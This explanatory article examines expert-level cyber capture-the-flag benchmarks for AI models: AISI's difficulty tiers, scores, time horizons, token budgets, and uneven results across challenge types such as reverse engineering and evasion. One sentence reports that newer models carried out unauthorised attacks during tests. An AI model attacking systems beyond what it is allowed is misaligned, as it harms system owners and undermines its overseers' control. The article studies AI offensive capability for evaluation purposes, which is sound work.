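# Expert-level cyber benchmarks for AI: does skill transfer across challenge types?

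## How expert-level cyber challenges work and what transfer means

Expert-level cyber benchmarks are sets of hacking challenges that measure how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Their builders grade each challenge by the skill and experience a human would need, and the top grade corresponds to at least ten years of work in the field. No model solved a challenge of that grade before April 2025, but in the spring of 2026 the two strongest models succeeded on about 70% of their attempts. Those models may have a general skill in computer security that would transfer to unfamiliar puzzles and to software that people actually use, or they may have become good at one kind of test. This difference affects whether the scores are a reliable warning about real attacks.

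### Capture-the-flag challenges

Most of the challenges are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which human hackers have long used for contests and training. Each is a self-contained security puzzle in which the solver has to recover a hidden string of text, called the flag.

Suppose the organisers of a beginners' contest hand out a page of gibberish with a note saying that a museum guard wrote it in a hurry. A player guesses that the guard moved every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. There are only 25 ways to do that, so the player tries them in turn. The seventh gives readable English, and the last line is FLAG{the_owl_sleeps_at_noon}. The player pastes that string into the contest website, which compares it with the stored answer and awards the points.

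An expert challenge works the same way. The designers build a target, plant a weakness in it, and put the flag where only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to read it. The check still compares the submitted string with the correct flag. The target might be a modern cipher with a subtle mistake in its code that could take a specialist most of a day to find.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles are convenient for testing AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) calls them the de facto benchmark for AI agents in security, and notes that success is unambiguous and that researchers can run the puzzles repeatedly in a controlled environment. However, a captured flag shows only that a puzzle was solved, not how. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), writing as organisers who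 watch students compete, worry that AI tools let students capture flags without having the skills that flags are meant to demonstrate. The same worry applies to AI models, because the flag alone doesn't show whether a model worked out the weakness or remembered the puzzle.

CTFs come in several challenge types, meaning kinds of work:

- **Cryptography:** find the mistake in a cipher, or in the way a program uses it, and read the protected message.
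- **Web exploitation:** make a website reveal or do something its owner did not intend.
- **Reverse engineering:** work out what a program does from its compiled form, without the code its programmers wrote.
- **Binary exploitation:** take control of a compiled program, usually through an error in how it handles memory.
- **Forensics:** reconstruct what happened on a system from the traces left behind.

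Language models became useful at these challenge types at different times. Macaulay and colleagues describe cryptography as the first, since its puzzles arrive as text and code. Compiled programs took longer because early models could make little sense of them and could not operate a debugger, the tool people use to step through a program as it runs. Models overcame these obstacles once developers connected them to such tools and let them act, read the output and try again. For a time, then, a model could be good at one type and nearly useless at another, which is a reason not to assume that skill transfers between types.

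### The four tiers

The ten-year grade comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023. Its suite covers vulnerability research, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography, among other skills. The full suite has 96 tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which also breaks down the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time.

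| Tier | Experience a human would typically need | Tasks in the 70-task subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | Under 1 year (2025 wording); roughly 1–3 years (2026 wording) | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The apprentice tier has two definitions because AISI changed its wording. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, defines an apprentice as someone with less than a year of experience. The UK government's press release for that report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, misstates the expert tier as "up to 10 years", when 10 years is the minimum. All these figures describe difficulty for humans, and a task that takes a person a decade of preparation need not be hard for a model.

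A tier score is an average over repeated attempts, usually five or ten per task. The model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, prompts and memory. It also has a token budget, which caps the text it may process in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). Both settings affect the score. When AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold, the same model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that newer models usually reach higher scores when the budget is large, so a tight cap can hide progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats capability as a curve over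 the budget, and any single score as one point on that curve. These effects make transfer harder to measure, because a better scaffold or a larger budget can raise a score even when the model hasn't changed.

### The score record

AISI found that models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks in late 2023. By 2025 the best models succeeded on about 50%, and that year AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert task. In March 2026 AISI still described success on expert tasks as occasional.

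Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, scored 73% on the expert tier in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens for each. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, according to *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, The Decoder's news report on AISI's results. In the same comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%.

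It also reports Mythos Preview's score as 68.6% rather than 73%. The reason is uncertain, but both expert-tier figures very probably belong to the older version of the model. AISI received a newer version that spring, but that version was stronger, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so it should have scored higher. The 68.6% figure also appears beside a result of three complete runs in ten on a simulated corporate network, which was the older version's result; the newer version completed six in ten.

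A change in the set of tasks is more plausible. AISI's 2026 analyses use 70, 71, 78, 95 or 96 tasks, depending on the purpose, and swapping a few expert tasks would be enough to move the average. If AISI reran the model, chance could also move it. The four percentages in the GPT-5.5 comparison exactly match 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes out of 105 attempts, which suggests 21 expert tasks with five attempts each. If the earlier figure had the same base, 73% would be 77 successes, and the two Mythos scores would differ by five attempts, the number made on a single task. This count is inferred from the percentages, but on any reasonable count the expert tier is small, and a gap of four or five points means very little. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is smaller still and, as The Decoder notes, within the margin of error, so both models' scores are best read as roughly 70%.

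Scores from different tiers are not always comparable. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview scored about 95% on technical non-expert tasks and 85% on apprentice tasks, but those runs had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth of the expert-tier budget.

By this point much of the suite was saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the practitioner tier. AISI reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the small budget. Each of those tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. A model could get much better at security work and its score on a saturated test would barely change.

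The spring scores reflect the models of that time. In July AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, performed about as well on all four tiers as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved on to newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, and AISI's autumn posts on those two cover unauthorised attacks the models carried out during tests.

### Two explanations for a high score

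One explanation is that a model that solves expert challenges has learned skills that are useful for any software: reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it breaks, testing the guess, and recovering when the guess is wrong. AISI leans towards this view. The Decoder reports that it regards the cyber results as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If that is right, there is no obvious reason for the improvement to be limited to the benchmark.

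The other explanation is benchmark-specific gain, a rise in score that does not appear on comparable tasks outside the benchmark. The best-known cause is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test's challenges, their solutions or the vulnerabilities behind them. CTFs are especially prone to contamination because players often publish write-ups, step-by-step accounts of how they solved a challenge. Macaulay and colleagues observe that web exploitation challenges start to become easier for AI as soon as a write-up exists.

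AISI's tasks are private, which protects well against memorised answers but less well against public write-ups of similar puzzles or public descriptions of the same flaw in another program. A model can also make gains specific to a benchmark without any leak. In the museum puzzle, the player knew that the gibberish had a solution, that a beginner could find it, and what the answer would look like. Puzzles nearly always come with such assurances, but someone examining a company's software has none of them, and there may be nothing to find. A model trained on thousands of puzzles could learn to rely on these assurances, which would raise its score without making it much more useful elsewhere.

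Both explanations can be true of the same score. Suppose the success rate on a benchmark rises from 40% to 70% between two versions of a model, while the success rate on newly written challenges of equal difficulty rises from 40% to 60%. Then 20 of the 30 points of improvement carried over to the new challenges. Real improvements are harder to split this way because testers don't have a perfectly matched second benchmark. The useful question about an expert-tier score is still how much of it carries over, and how different the other challenges can be before it stops doing so.

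### Near, far and field transfer

Three terms, some of them from the psychology of learning, describe how far skill transfers. Near transfer is success on new challenges of a type already practised. Far transfer is success on a type that was not practised. Field transfer is success on real systems not built as tests. Someone who has practised on ciphers like the museum guard's shows near transfer by breaking a cipher with a new twist, far transfer by solving a website puzzle, and field transfer by finding a flaw in the encryption of a messaging app that people use.

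Developers disclose little about their AI models' training data, so when a leading model does well on an obscure type of challenge, outsiders can rarely tell whether it had practised that type in training. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the training themselves, though they usually do this with smaller models.

Failures can also mislead, because they don't always show a lack of security skill. At Insomni'hack, a human contest that Macaulay and colleagues followed, the top team used AI and solved 27 of 30 challenges. The three it didn't solve were a challenge of about eight gigabytes that was too large for the tools to take in, a video game on a physical console, and a task that required persuading the organisers in person. None of these seems to be a failure of security skill in the ordinary sense, and at least the first two had more to do with what the software could access.

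Cyber ranges, which fall between puzzles and real targets, are simulated computer networks in which an attack takes many linked steps. They matter because even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, as AISI points out, whereas a real attack may chain dozens of steps across many machines. But people build ranges as tests and know they contain weaknesses, so success on one does not count as field transfer. The UK government similarly cautioned that AISI's results as a whole come from controlled tests, not real-world use.

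The two explanations imply different results at each of these distances. The comparison is fair only if the model has a similar budget and tools and the new tasks are about as hard as the old ones, since any model will do worse on harder tasks.

| Test | What transferable skill predicts | What benchmark-specific gain predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New challenges of a practised type (near transfer) | Success rates close to those on older challenges of equal difficulty | A clear drop, largest where solutions to the older challenges were public |
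| Other challenge types (far transfer) | Improvement on many types, including those with little practice | Improvement mainly on the practised types |
| Simulated networks | Models with better CTF scores also get further through linked attacks | CTF scores climb while progress through networks lags |
| Real software (field transfer) | Models find more real, previously unknown flaws as their scores rise | Scores rise with little change in what models find |

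## What a difficulty tier based on human experience measures

Solving an expert-tier task, which people need ten years to learn to do, doesn't by itself show that a model has the other skills those ten years teach. Someone who can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head has usually practised for years, and is probably also good at estimating quantities and noticing when a sum looks off. A pocket calculator gets the same answer but can do neither. Language models are far less narrow than calculators, but what one solved task shows about a model still depends on how closely the skill behind it is linked to the rest of an expert's skill.

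### What ten years of practice give a person

Psychologists have mostly found human expertise to be narrow. In Chase and Simon's *Perception in Chess* (1973), a master, a strong club player and a beginner looked at a chess position for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. With pieces scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, although later experiments found that a small one remains. The master's advantage came from patterns learned over years of play, few of which appear on a random board, rather than from a better memory in general.

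*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who practised repeating spoken digits for more than 230 hours. He went from the usual seven digits to 79, partly by turning them into running times, which he knew well as a runner. The skill didn't transfer to consonants; when tested on them, he could repeat about six. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviews studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training, and reports that the benefits to other skills were smaller in better-designed studies.

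The figure of ten years also comes from chess. Simon and Chase noted in *Skill in Chess* (1973) that almost nobody became a grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense study. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer extended the idea to music in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993). They argued that expertise depends on practice designed to fix particular weaknesses, rather than on years of experience. By the age of 18, the best violinists at a Berlin academy had practised alone for about 7,400 hours, compared with about 3,400 for students training to be music teachers.

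Critics accept that practice matters but doubt that it explains as much as Ericsson thought. Gobet and Campitelli (2007) surveyed Argentine chess players and found that one had become a master after about 3,000 hours of practice, while another had needed more than 23,000. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) pooled the available studies and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music and less than 1% in professions. Security work is a profession, so "ten years or more" is at best a rough guide to what a particular person can do.

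There is less evidence on how specialised security experts are. The NICE Framework, a catalogue of security jobs from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists dozens of separate work roles. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, a notice recruiting professionals for a study in early 2026, offers them tasks matched to their skills. This is only weak evidence of specialisation, but the matching would be pointless if any experienced professional could do every task. But Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a notice for a study of expert hackers at Stanford, lists planning and iterative problem solving among the "hard-to-measure tacit skills" the study is meant to examine. Such skills would help with almost any challenge.

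Someone who works in security for ten years probably learns both patterns specific to their specialty and general habits of investigation. If models are like people in this respect, the patterns transfer poorly to other types of challenge, and the habits may transfer better. Solving an expert challenge doesn't show which of the two a model relied on.

When a human expert solves a hard challenge, it is good evidence of many easier skills, because hardly anyone learns to break a modern cipher without picking up a lot of ordinary competence on the way. The same solve is weaker evidence for a model, which learns in a different order and from far more text than a person could read. A model could know the patterns in every specialty, which no person has time to learn, and still be weak at something a second-year analyst does daily. AISI's lower tiers are a partial check on this. GPT-5.5's 99% on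 practitioner tasks is reassuring, but only to a degree, because all four tiers consist of the same kind of puzzle.

### Time horizons

Difficulty can also be measured by how long a task takes people, rather than by their experience. METR, a research non-profit, popularized this measure in March 2025 with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that this is not the time an agent can work unattended. A model with a one-hour horizon may take four minutes to finish a task that takes a human expert an hour.

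To estimate a horizon, researchers run a model on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to the results. The usual curve is logistic:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% horizon, and s is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from 10 to 20 minutes lowers the model's log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) by as much as going from 5 to 10 hours. With a slope of 1, each doubling of task time lowers the log-odds by 1.

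A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% horizon of about 23 minutes. An 80% success rate means four successes for every failure, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39 doublings shorter than an hour. Since 2 to the power of 1.39 is about 2.6, the 80% horizon is 60 / 2.6, or about 23 minutes.

| Time a human expert needs | Model's chance of success |
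|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 23 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 73% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 27% |
| 4 hours | 12% |

With a slope of 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would drop to about nine minutes. Two models can therefore have the same 50% horizon but differ greatly in reliability.

AISI reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on its cyber suite, with each attempt capped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It says the 16-minute figure applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite.

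The human times are a large source of error. Researchers often take them from contests, which publish the time of the first team to solve a challenge. The fastest team is quicker than a typical expert, and its members may have worked in parallel. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that *Cybench* and *NYU CTF Bench*, two public sets of CTF challenges, draw on first-solve times and team scores, while *BountyBench* uses dollar amounts. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, relied heavily on first-solve times and agreed with a commenter's suggestion that they made the horizons too short.

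The effect may be large, since two groups using METR's method arrived at horizons about ten times apart. Using five benchmarks, Peters estimated that the best models in June 2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, a figure repeated in Peters's *extending cyber task horizons* (2025). AISI estimated that it was over an hour by the middle of that year. But Peters also gave each model a single attempt, so the human times may not explain the whole gap.

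This kind of error affects growth rates less. If every human time in a study is too short by a factor of three, every horizon is too short by the same factor, and the time it takes the horizon to double does not change. Peters found a doubling time of about five months. AISI estimated eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software engineering imply 4.2 months.

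The doubling time may have dropped from eight months to 4.7 partly because the two trends start at different dates. The eight-month trend starts in early 2023, and the 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The doubling time also depends on the starting date in a later Lyptus study that timed ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives it as 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months counting from 2024. Progress did speed up, but these numbers don't show that it sped up between November and February.

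### Long tasks and expert tasks

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above AISI's trend and reached the limit of what the suite could measure. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview's perfect record on the suite's six longest tasks, which take eight to 12 hours. It solved five of them every time under the small cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

Yet the same two models failed on about 30% of their attempts at expert tasks, even with 20 times as many tokens. If the long tasks and the expert tasks come from one pool, the models fail on tasks other than those that take people longest.

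The two sets of tasks very probably come from one pool, because AISI calls both "narrow cyber tasks" and says it assigns a human time to every task in that suite. If so, none of GPT-5.5's 30 failures on the expert tier were on the six longest tasks. If all six belong to the expert tier, GPT-5.5 succeeded on all 30 attempts at them and on 45 of 75 attempts (60%) at the shorter expert tasks. If some of the six belong to a lower tier, its success rate on the shorter expert tasks was between 60% and 71%.

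This argument may not hold if AISI calculated its horizons on something close to its 70-task comparison subset, which contains only eight of what seem to be 21 expert tasks. The failures could then be among the other 13 expert tasks, which are newer and might be long.

Results on the lower tiers support the same conclusion without that weakness. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview scored 85% on apprentice tasks. That score came under the same cap as the model's results on tasks of eight hours or more, which it never failed. AISI tested different versions of the model for the two measurements, and the newer one might have done better on the apprentice tasks. Even so, if human time and human experience measured the same thing, it would be strange for a model to fail some apprentice tasks but never the longest ones.

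The time a task takes people is a different measure from the expertise it requires. Suppose a malicious program is wrapped in 40 layers of disguise, each of which comes off in the same way. A junior analyst could remove them all in ten hours, and would mostly need patience. Now suppose a cipher has one subtle flaw that the junior analyst would never find, but that a specialist recognises within 40 minutes, having seen something like it years ago. The cipher takes less time but requires more expertise. A model doesn't get bored, so the malicious program may be easier for it.

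Difficulty also varies from model to model. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even though their average scores are higher. The tiers of FrontierCyber, another cyber benchmark, also don't rank difficulty consistently for models. A single difficulty scale, whether in years or hours, hides much of this variation.

### What the token budget does to a score

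The cap of 2.5 million tokens is deliberately low. AISI says that without it, success rates on its suite are too high for it to calculate a horizon. Locating the 50% or 80% point on a logistic curve requires tasks that the model fails. If a model never fails, a longer horizon always fits the data at least as well as a shorter one, so there is no best estimate. METR has a similar problem, and *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of excluding models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours from the trend.

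AISI's tests give an idea of how much ability the low cap hides. The success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a little over four doublings, so if each added five points, the larger budget would add more than 20. Attempts with the larger budget weren't expensive at AISI's prices, costing about $10 on average and never more than $60.

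McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on 71 of AISI's tasks, and all ten were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. They also broke down the improvement between generations of models. Newer models solved tasks that older ones couldn't, solved tasks more consistently over five attempts, and needed fewer tokens for the tasks they solved. The first two gains were larger on the harder tasks. A gap between two models on the expert tier can reflect any of these three improvements, but only the first means that the better model can do something new.

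In those runs, the software signaled whether the model had completed the task. With that signal, a model can use a large token budget to keep trying until something works, so extra tokens may help less on a real system, where nothing confirms whether a guess is right.

The budget also interacts with task length. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any model had needed, over 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. A task that takes a person a minute costs a model thousands of tokens, and one that takes an hour costs millions. A fixed cap therefore cuts off long tasks first, and some of the decline that a time horizon describes is just the model running out of budget. AISI's estimates of the 80% horizon move a great deal when the cap does:

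| Models | Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | Horizon at 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The frontier in mid-2026 | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The fitted trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three. The Lyptus study also found that results depend on the budget, with a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours at two million tokens and 10.5 hours at ten million.

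The 14-hour figure is somewhat doubtful because it seems to lie beyond the data. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described it in May. AISI used a penalised fit, which keeps the curve from running off to infinity when a model rarely fails, and at that length the estimate depends partly on the penalty. The two-hour figure is also odd, because scores on tasks of eight hours and more were perfect at the same cap. That can happen if failures on shorter tasks pull the whole curve down. It is another sign that human time explains only part of what makes a task hard for these models.

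AISI has responded to saturation by building harder tests. But *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already solved AISI's hardened network in every completed run.

### How much a few expert tasks can show

The estimate of 21 expert tasks and 105 attempts, inferred from the percentages in The Decoder, is fairly secure. The tier can have at most 34 tasks, because only 34 fall outside the 70-task subset. Within that limit, and assuming AISI's usual five attempts per task, 21 is the only number of tasks that produces all four percentages. Larger totals, such as 185 attempts at 37 tasks, would also fit the percentages but exceed the limit.

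GPT-5.5's 71% comes from 105 attempts, five at each of 21 tasks. These attempts aren't independent, because a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again. If they were, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) would give a 95% range of 62% to 79%. In the extreme case, where the model solves each task either always or never, five attempts at a task carry no more information than one. That leaves only 21 observations, and the range widens to about 50% to 86%.

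The wide range is more relevant to transfer because it reflects how the score might have differed if AISI had picked a different 21 challenges. The narrow range assumes that extra attempts at the same challenge are as informative as new challenges, but repeating a challenge helps very little in predicting performance on others. The equivalent wide range for Claude Opus 4.7's 49% is 29% to 68%. The two models' wide ranges overlap, but both models attempted the same challenges, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score on its own.

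The uncertainty is greater for smaller groups of tasks. A model that always solved six of the eight expert tasks in the comparison subset, and never the other two, would score 75%, with a range of about 41% to 93%. A perfect record on the six longest tasks is compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% on long tasks in general. The contrast between long tasks and expert tasks is therefore evidence about the difficulty rankings in AISI's suite, but it doesn't establish that eight-hour security work is easy for models.

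None of this casts much doubt on the rise in success over time. No model could solve a task in this tier before April 2025, the best models now usually succeed, and 21 tasks are enough to show that change. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from the security firm Irregular, reports a similar jump on challenges graded by a different scheme. On a fixed set of Irregular's hardest challenges, average success was near zero until the middle of 2025 and about 60% by late autumn, although Irregular changed models and scaffolds over that period.

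### The case for keeping human baselines

Given these problems with human-based tiers, evaluators might do better to grade tasks by how often models solve them. McFadyen and colleagues do this for part of their analysis, rating tasks as harder when their median success rate across models is lower. This works well for comparing a fixed group of models, but it is circular as a way to track progress, because a task becomes "easier" whenever models improve, and adding a new model can change the grade of an unchanged task.

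AISI acknowledges that different experts would have produced different times, and that it has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks. It keeps human baselines because it considers them more objective than the alternatives. Human times also help predict how many tokens a model will need. They are a better measure of difficulty than tiers because someone can check them with a stopwatch, whereas a tier is a judgement about who could solve a task.

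The tiers still indicate whose work a model can now do, which matters to governments. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which people had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The harder CTFs were very difficult for both novices and technical users, some of whom had a background in security. RAND reports that people with no security expertise can solve all of those challenges with newer AI agents. The human grade accurately reflected who could solve them unaided or with a chatbot's advice, but their difficulty stopped being a barrier once the software could do the work itself.

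## How models' scores differ across types of challenge

A tier score averages over types of challenge, and models can be much better at some types than at others. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, the firm Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on its own Atomic Challenges, a suite of 22 well-defined tasks in three areas.

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
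|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | 51% | 52% |

Evasion scores had the most room to improve but barely changed. Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once and had a perfect average in the first two areas, so the two tasks it never solved must both be evasion tasks. Its success rate on the other evasion tasks was therefore above 52%. It seems to be fairly good at some kinds of evasion and unable to do others.

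The suite is small, but both models attempted the same tasks. If all three areas depended on a single skill, an upgrade that eliminated the failures in two of them should have helped at least a little in the third.

### Uneven gains from one upgrade

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the same two models on other security benchmarks. Percentage points are a poor way to compare gains here because a model that already scores 79% has little room to improve, so the table also gives the change in the odds of success (successes per failure).

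| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out what compiled programs do | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 |
| ExploitGym | Turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Complete long software-security tasks | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5 |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion only | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% | 1.04 |

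One upgrade multiplied the odds of success by nearly six in reverse engineering and by about one and a half in two other types of challenge, but didn't change them in evasion. We'd expect this if the types share some skill but not all of it, or if OpenAI had trained Astra especially hard on reverse engineering.

A model may score low on one type of challenge because it is weak at that type or because those tasks are harder. We need other models' scores on the same tasks to tell which.

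### Differences within reverse engineering

SRE-Bench (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*) allows that comparison. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing its 19 private programs, which average about 17,000 lines of code. The programs are compiled into 262 versions, many with added protection against analysis. Each version has six tasks, and a model solves it only by completing all six.

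The team included researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and five of those companies' models also ran without safeguards or budget limits. The table shows how often four of these models solved a version in a single attempt. Firmware has no row of its own because that group has only six versions.

| Kind of program | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
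| Network protocols | 94% | 98% | 90% | 95% |
| File formats | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 20% | 8% | 84% | 88% |
| Games | 13% | 5% | 54% | 68% |
| All 262 versions | 56% | 54% | 82% | 88% |

All four models did worst on games and second worst on malware, whichever company made them, so most of the unevenness comes from the tasks rather than from particular models' specialities. But Mythos 5.1 solved only 5% of the games while Astra solved 68%, even though Mythos 5.1 did slightly better on network protocols and equally well on file formats. A model that is excellent at reverse engineering one kind of program can therefore still be poor at another.

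The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates these gaps. In the games, a model has to find six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play. In Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) runs with safeguards and limits, Sol found an average of 3.5 of the six behaviours (59%) but never all six, so it solved 0% of the game versions. On network protocols, it completed an average of 4.4 of six tasks (74%) and solved 66% of the versions.

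Scores also depend on the instructions. The malware tasks require a tool that cleans an infected system without damaging the user's data. Adding one sentence about how the cleanup would be graded raised Opus 5.5's overall score from 76% to 82%. If that whole gain came from the 64 malware versions, its success rate on malware rose by about 24 points. Some of its apparent weakness at malware was therefore a misunderstanding of the task. Mythos 5.1 gained less than one point overall from the same sentence, so it probably had a different problem.

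Program size also affected scores: GPT-5.5 could reverse-engineer software, but it struggled when the program was both large and unfamiliar. It solved only 10 of the 262 versions in the runs with limits, though it succeeded on about 70% of its attempts in AISI's expert tier. Because AISI's suite includes reverse engineering, this gap looks like a failure of near transfer. But GPT-5.5 solved all eight versions of a new compression program of only about 1,100 lines that Spence and colleagues gave it, and all eight versions of a lightly modified public program. On a large, original compression program, it solved three of eight.

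### Do refusals explain Claude Opus 5's score?

OpenAI's comparison lists Claude Opus 5 at 12.5% on SRE-Bench and Astra at 88.0%. Models sometimes refuse security work, so the low score might reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill.

Outright refusals explain very little of Opus 5's low score. The model produced a gradable result in 256 of 262 runs and solved 32 of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI allows for refusals in biology tests by counting every refusal as a success, which gives an upper limit on the score. On one of those tests, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. Counting all six of Opus 5's missing results as successes raises its score from 12.2% (32 of 262) to 14.5% (38 of 262).

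The test conditions explain more of the difference in scores. Opus 5 had its safeguards on and was limited to 500 steps and six hours, while the scores for Astra and Sol in OpenAI's comparison come from runs without safeguards or budget limits. The fair comparison with Sol is under the same conditions, where Opus 5 solved 12.5% and Sol solved 31.5%. Spence and colleagues didn't run Opus 5 without the limits. Its safeguards could also have made it less thorough without making it refuse, which a count of refusals wouldn't show.

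Such conditions can make scores misleading, as with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1. On programs compiled with one fixed group of settings, Fable completed 5.33 of six tasks on average, compared with Sol's 4.69. With protection added, Fable fell to 0.32 and Sol to 2.50. But Mythos 5.1, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards, did about equally well with and without protection in the unrestricted runs, solving about 52% of protected versions and 54% of unprotected ones. Fable's low score on protected programs therefore probably came from the safeguards, the limits or the scaffold rather than a lack of skill. All three changed at once, so it's unclear which was responsible.

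Refusals affected Astra's score. With its safeguards on, Astra has no gradable result for any game or firmware version. It solved 149 of the remaining 181 versions, or 82%. Its success rate across all 262 versions could be anywhere from 57% to 88%, depending on how the missing runs would have gone. Games were Astra's weakest area in the unrestricted runs, so leaving them out made its average look better.

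### Knowing about security and doing it

Models' scores differ even more between knowledge tests and practical tasks. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) combines question-and-answer tests of security knowledge with CTFs, simulated networks, and contests in which two AI teams attack each other's systems while defending their own. The paper summarises the results as 70–89% on knowledge and 20–50% on execution.

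Subtracting one of those ranges from the other isn't very meaningful, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions and a win rate in a contest depends on the opponent. The rankings are more informative. The open model Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 scored about the same on a knowledge test called CyberMetric (88% and 87%), but on the CTFs in Cybench, Qwen3-32B scored 10% and GPT-5 scored 28%. Security knowledge was not enough to predict which model would solve more of the challenges. These are 2025 models, and the authors work for a company that makes two of the models they tested.

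*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) measured practical work in finer detail by giving models partial credit for reaching checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold. The study tested ten models on ten challenges, with a price cap that excluded the most expensive models. The best, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35% of the checkpoints on average.

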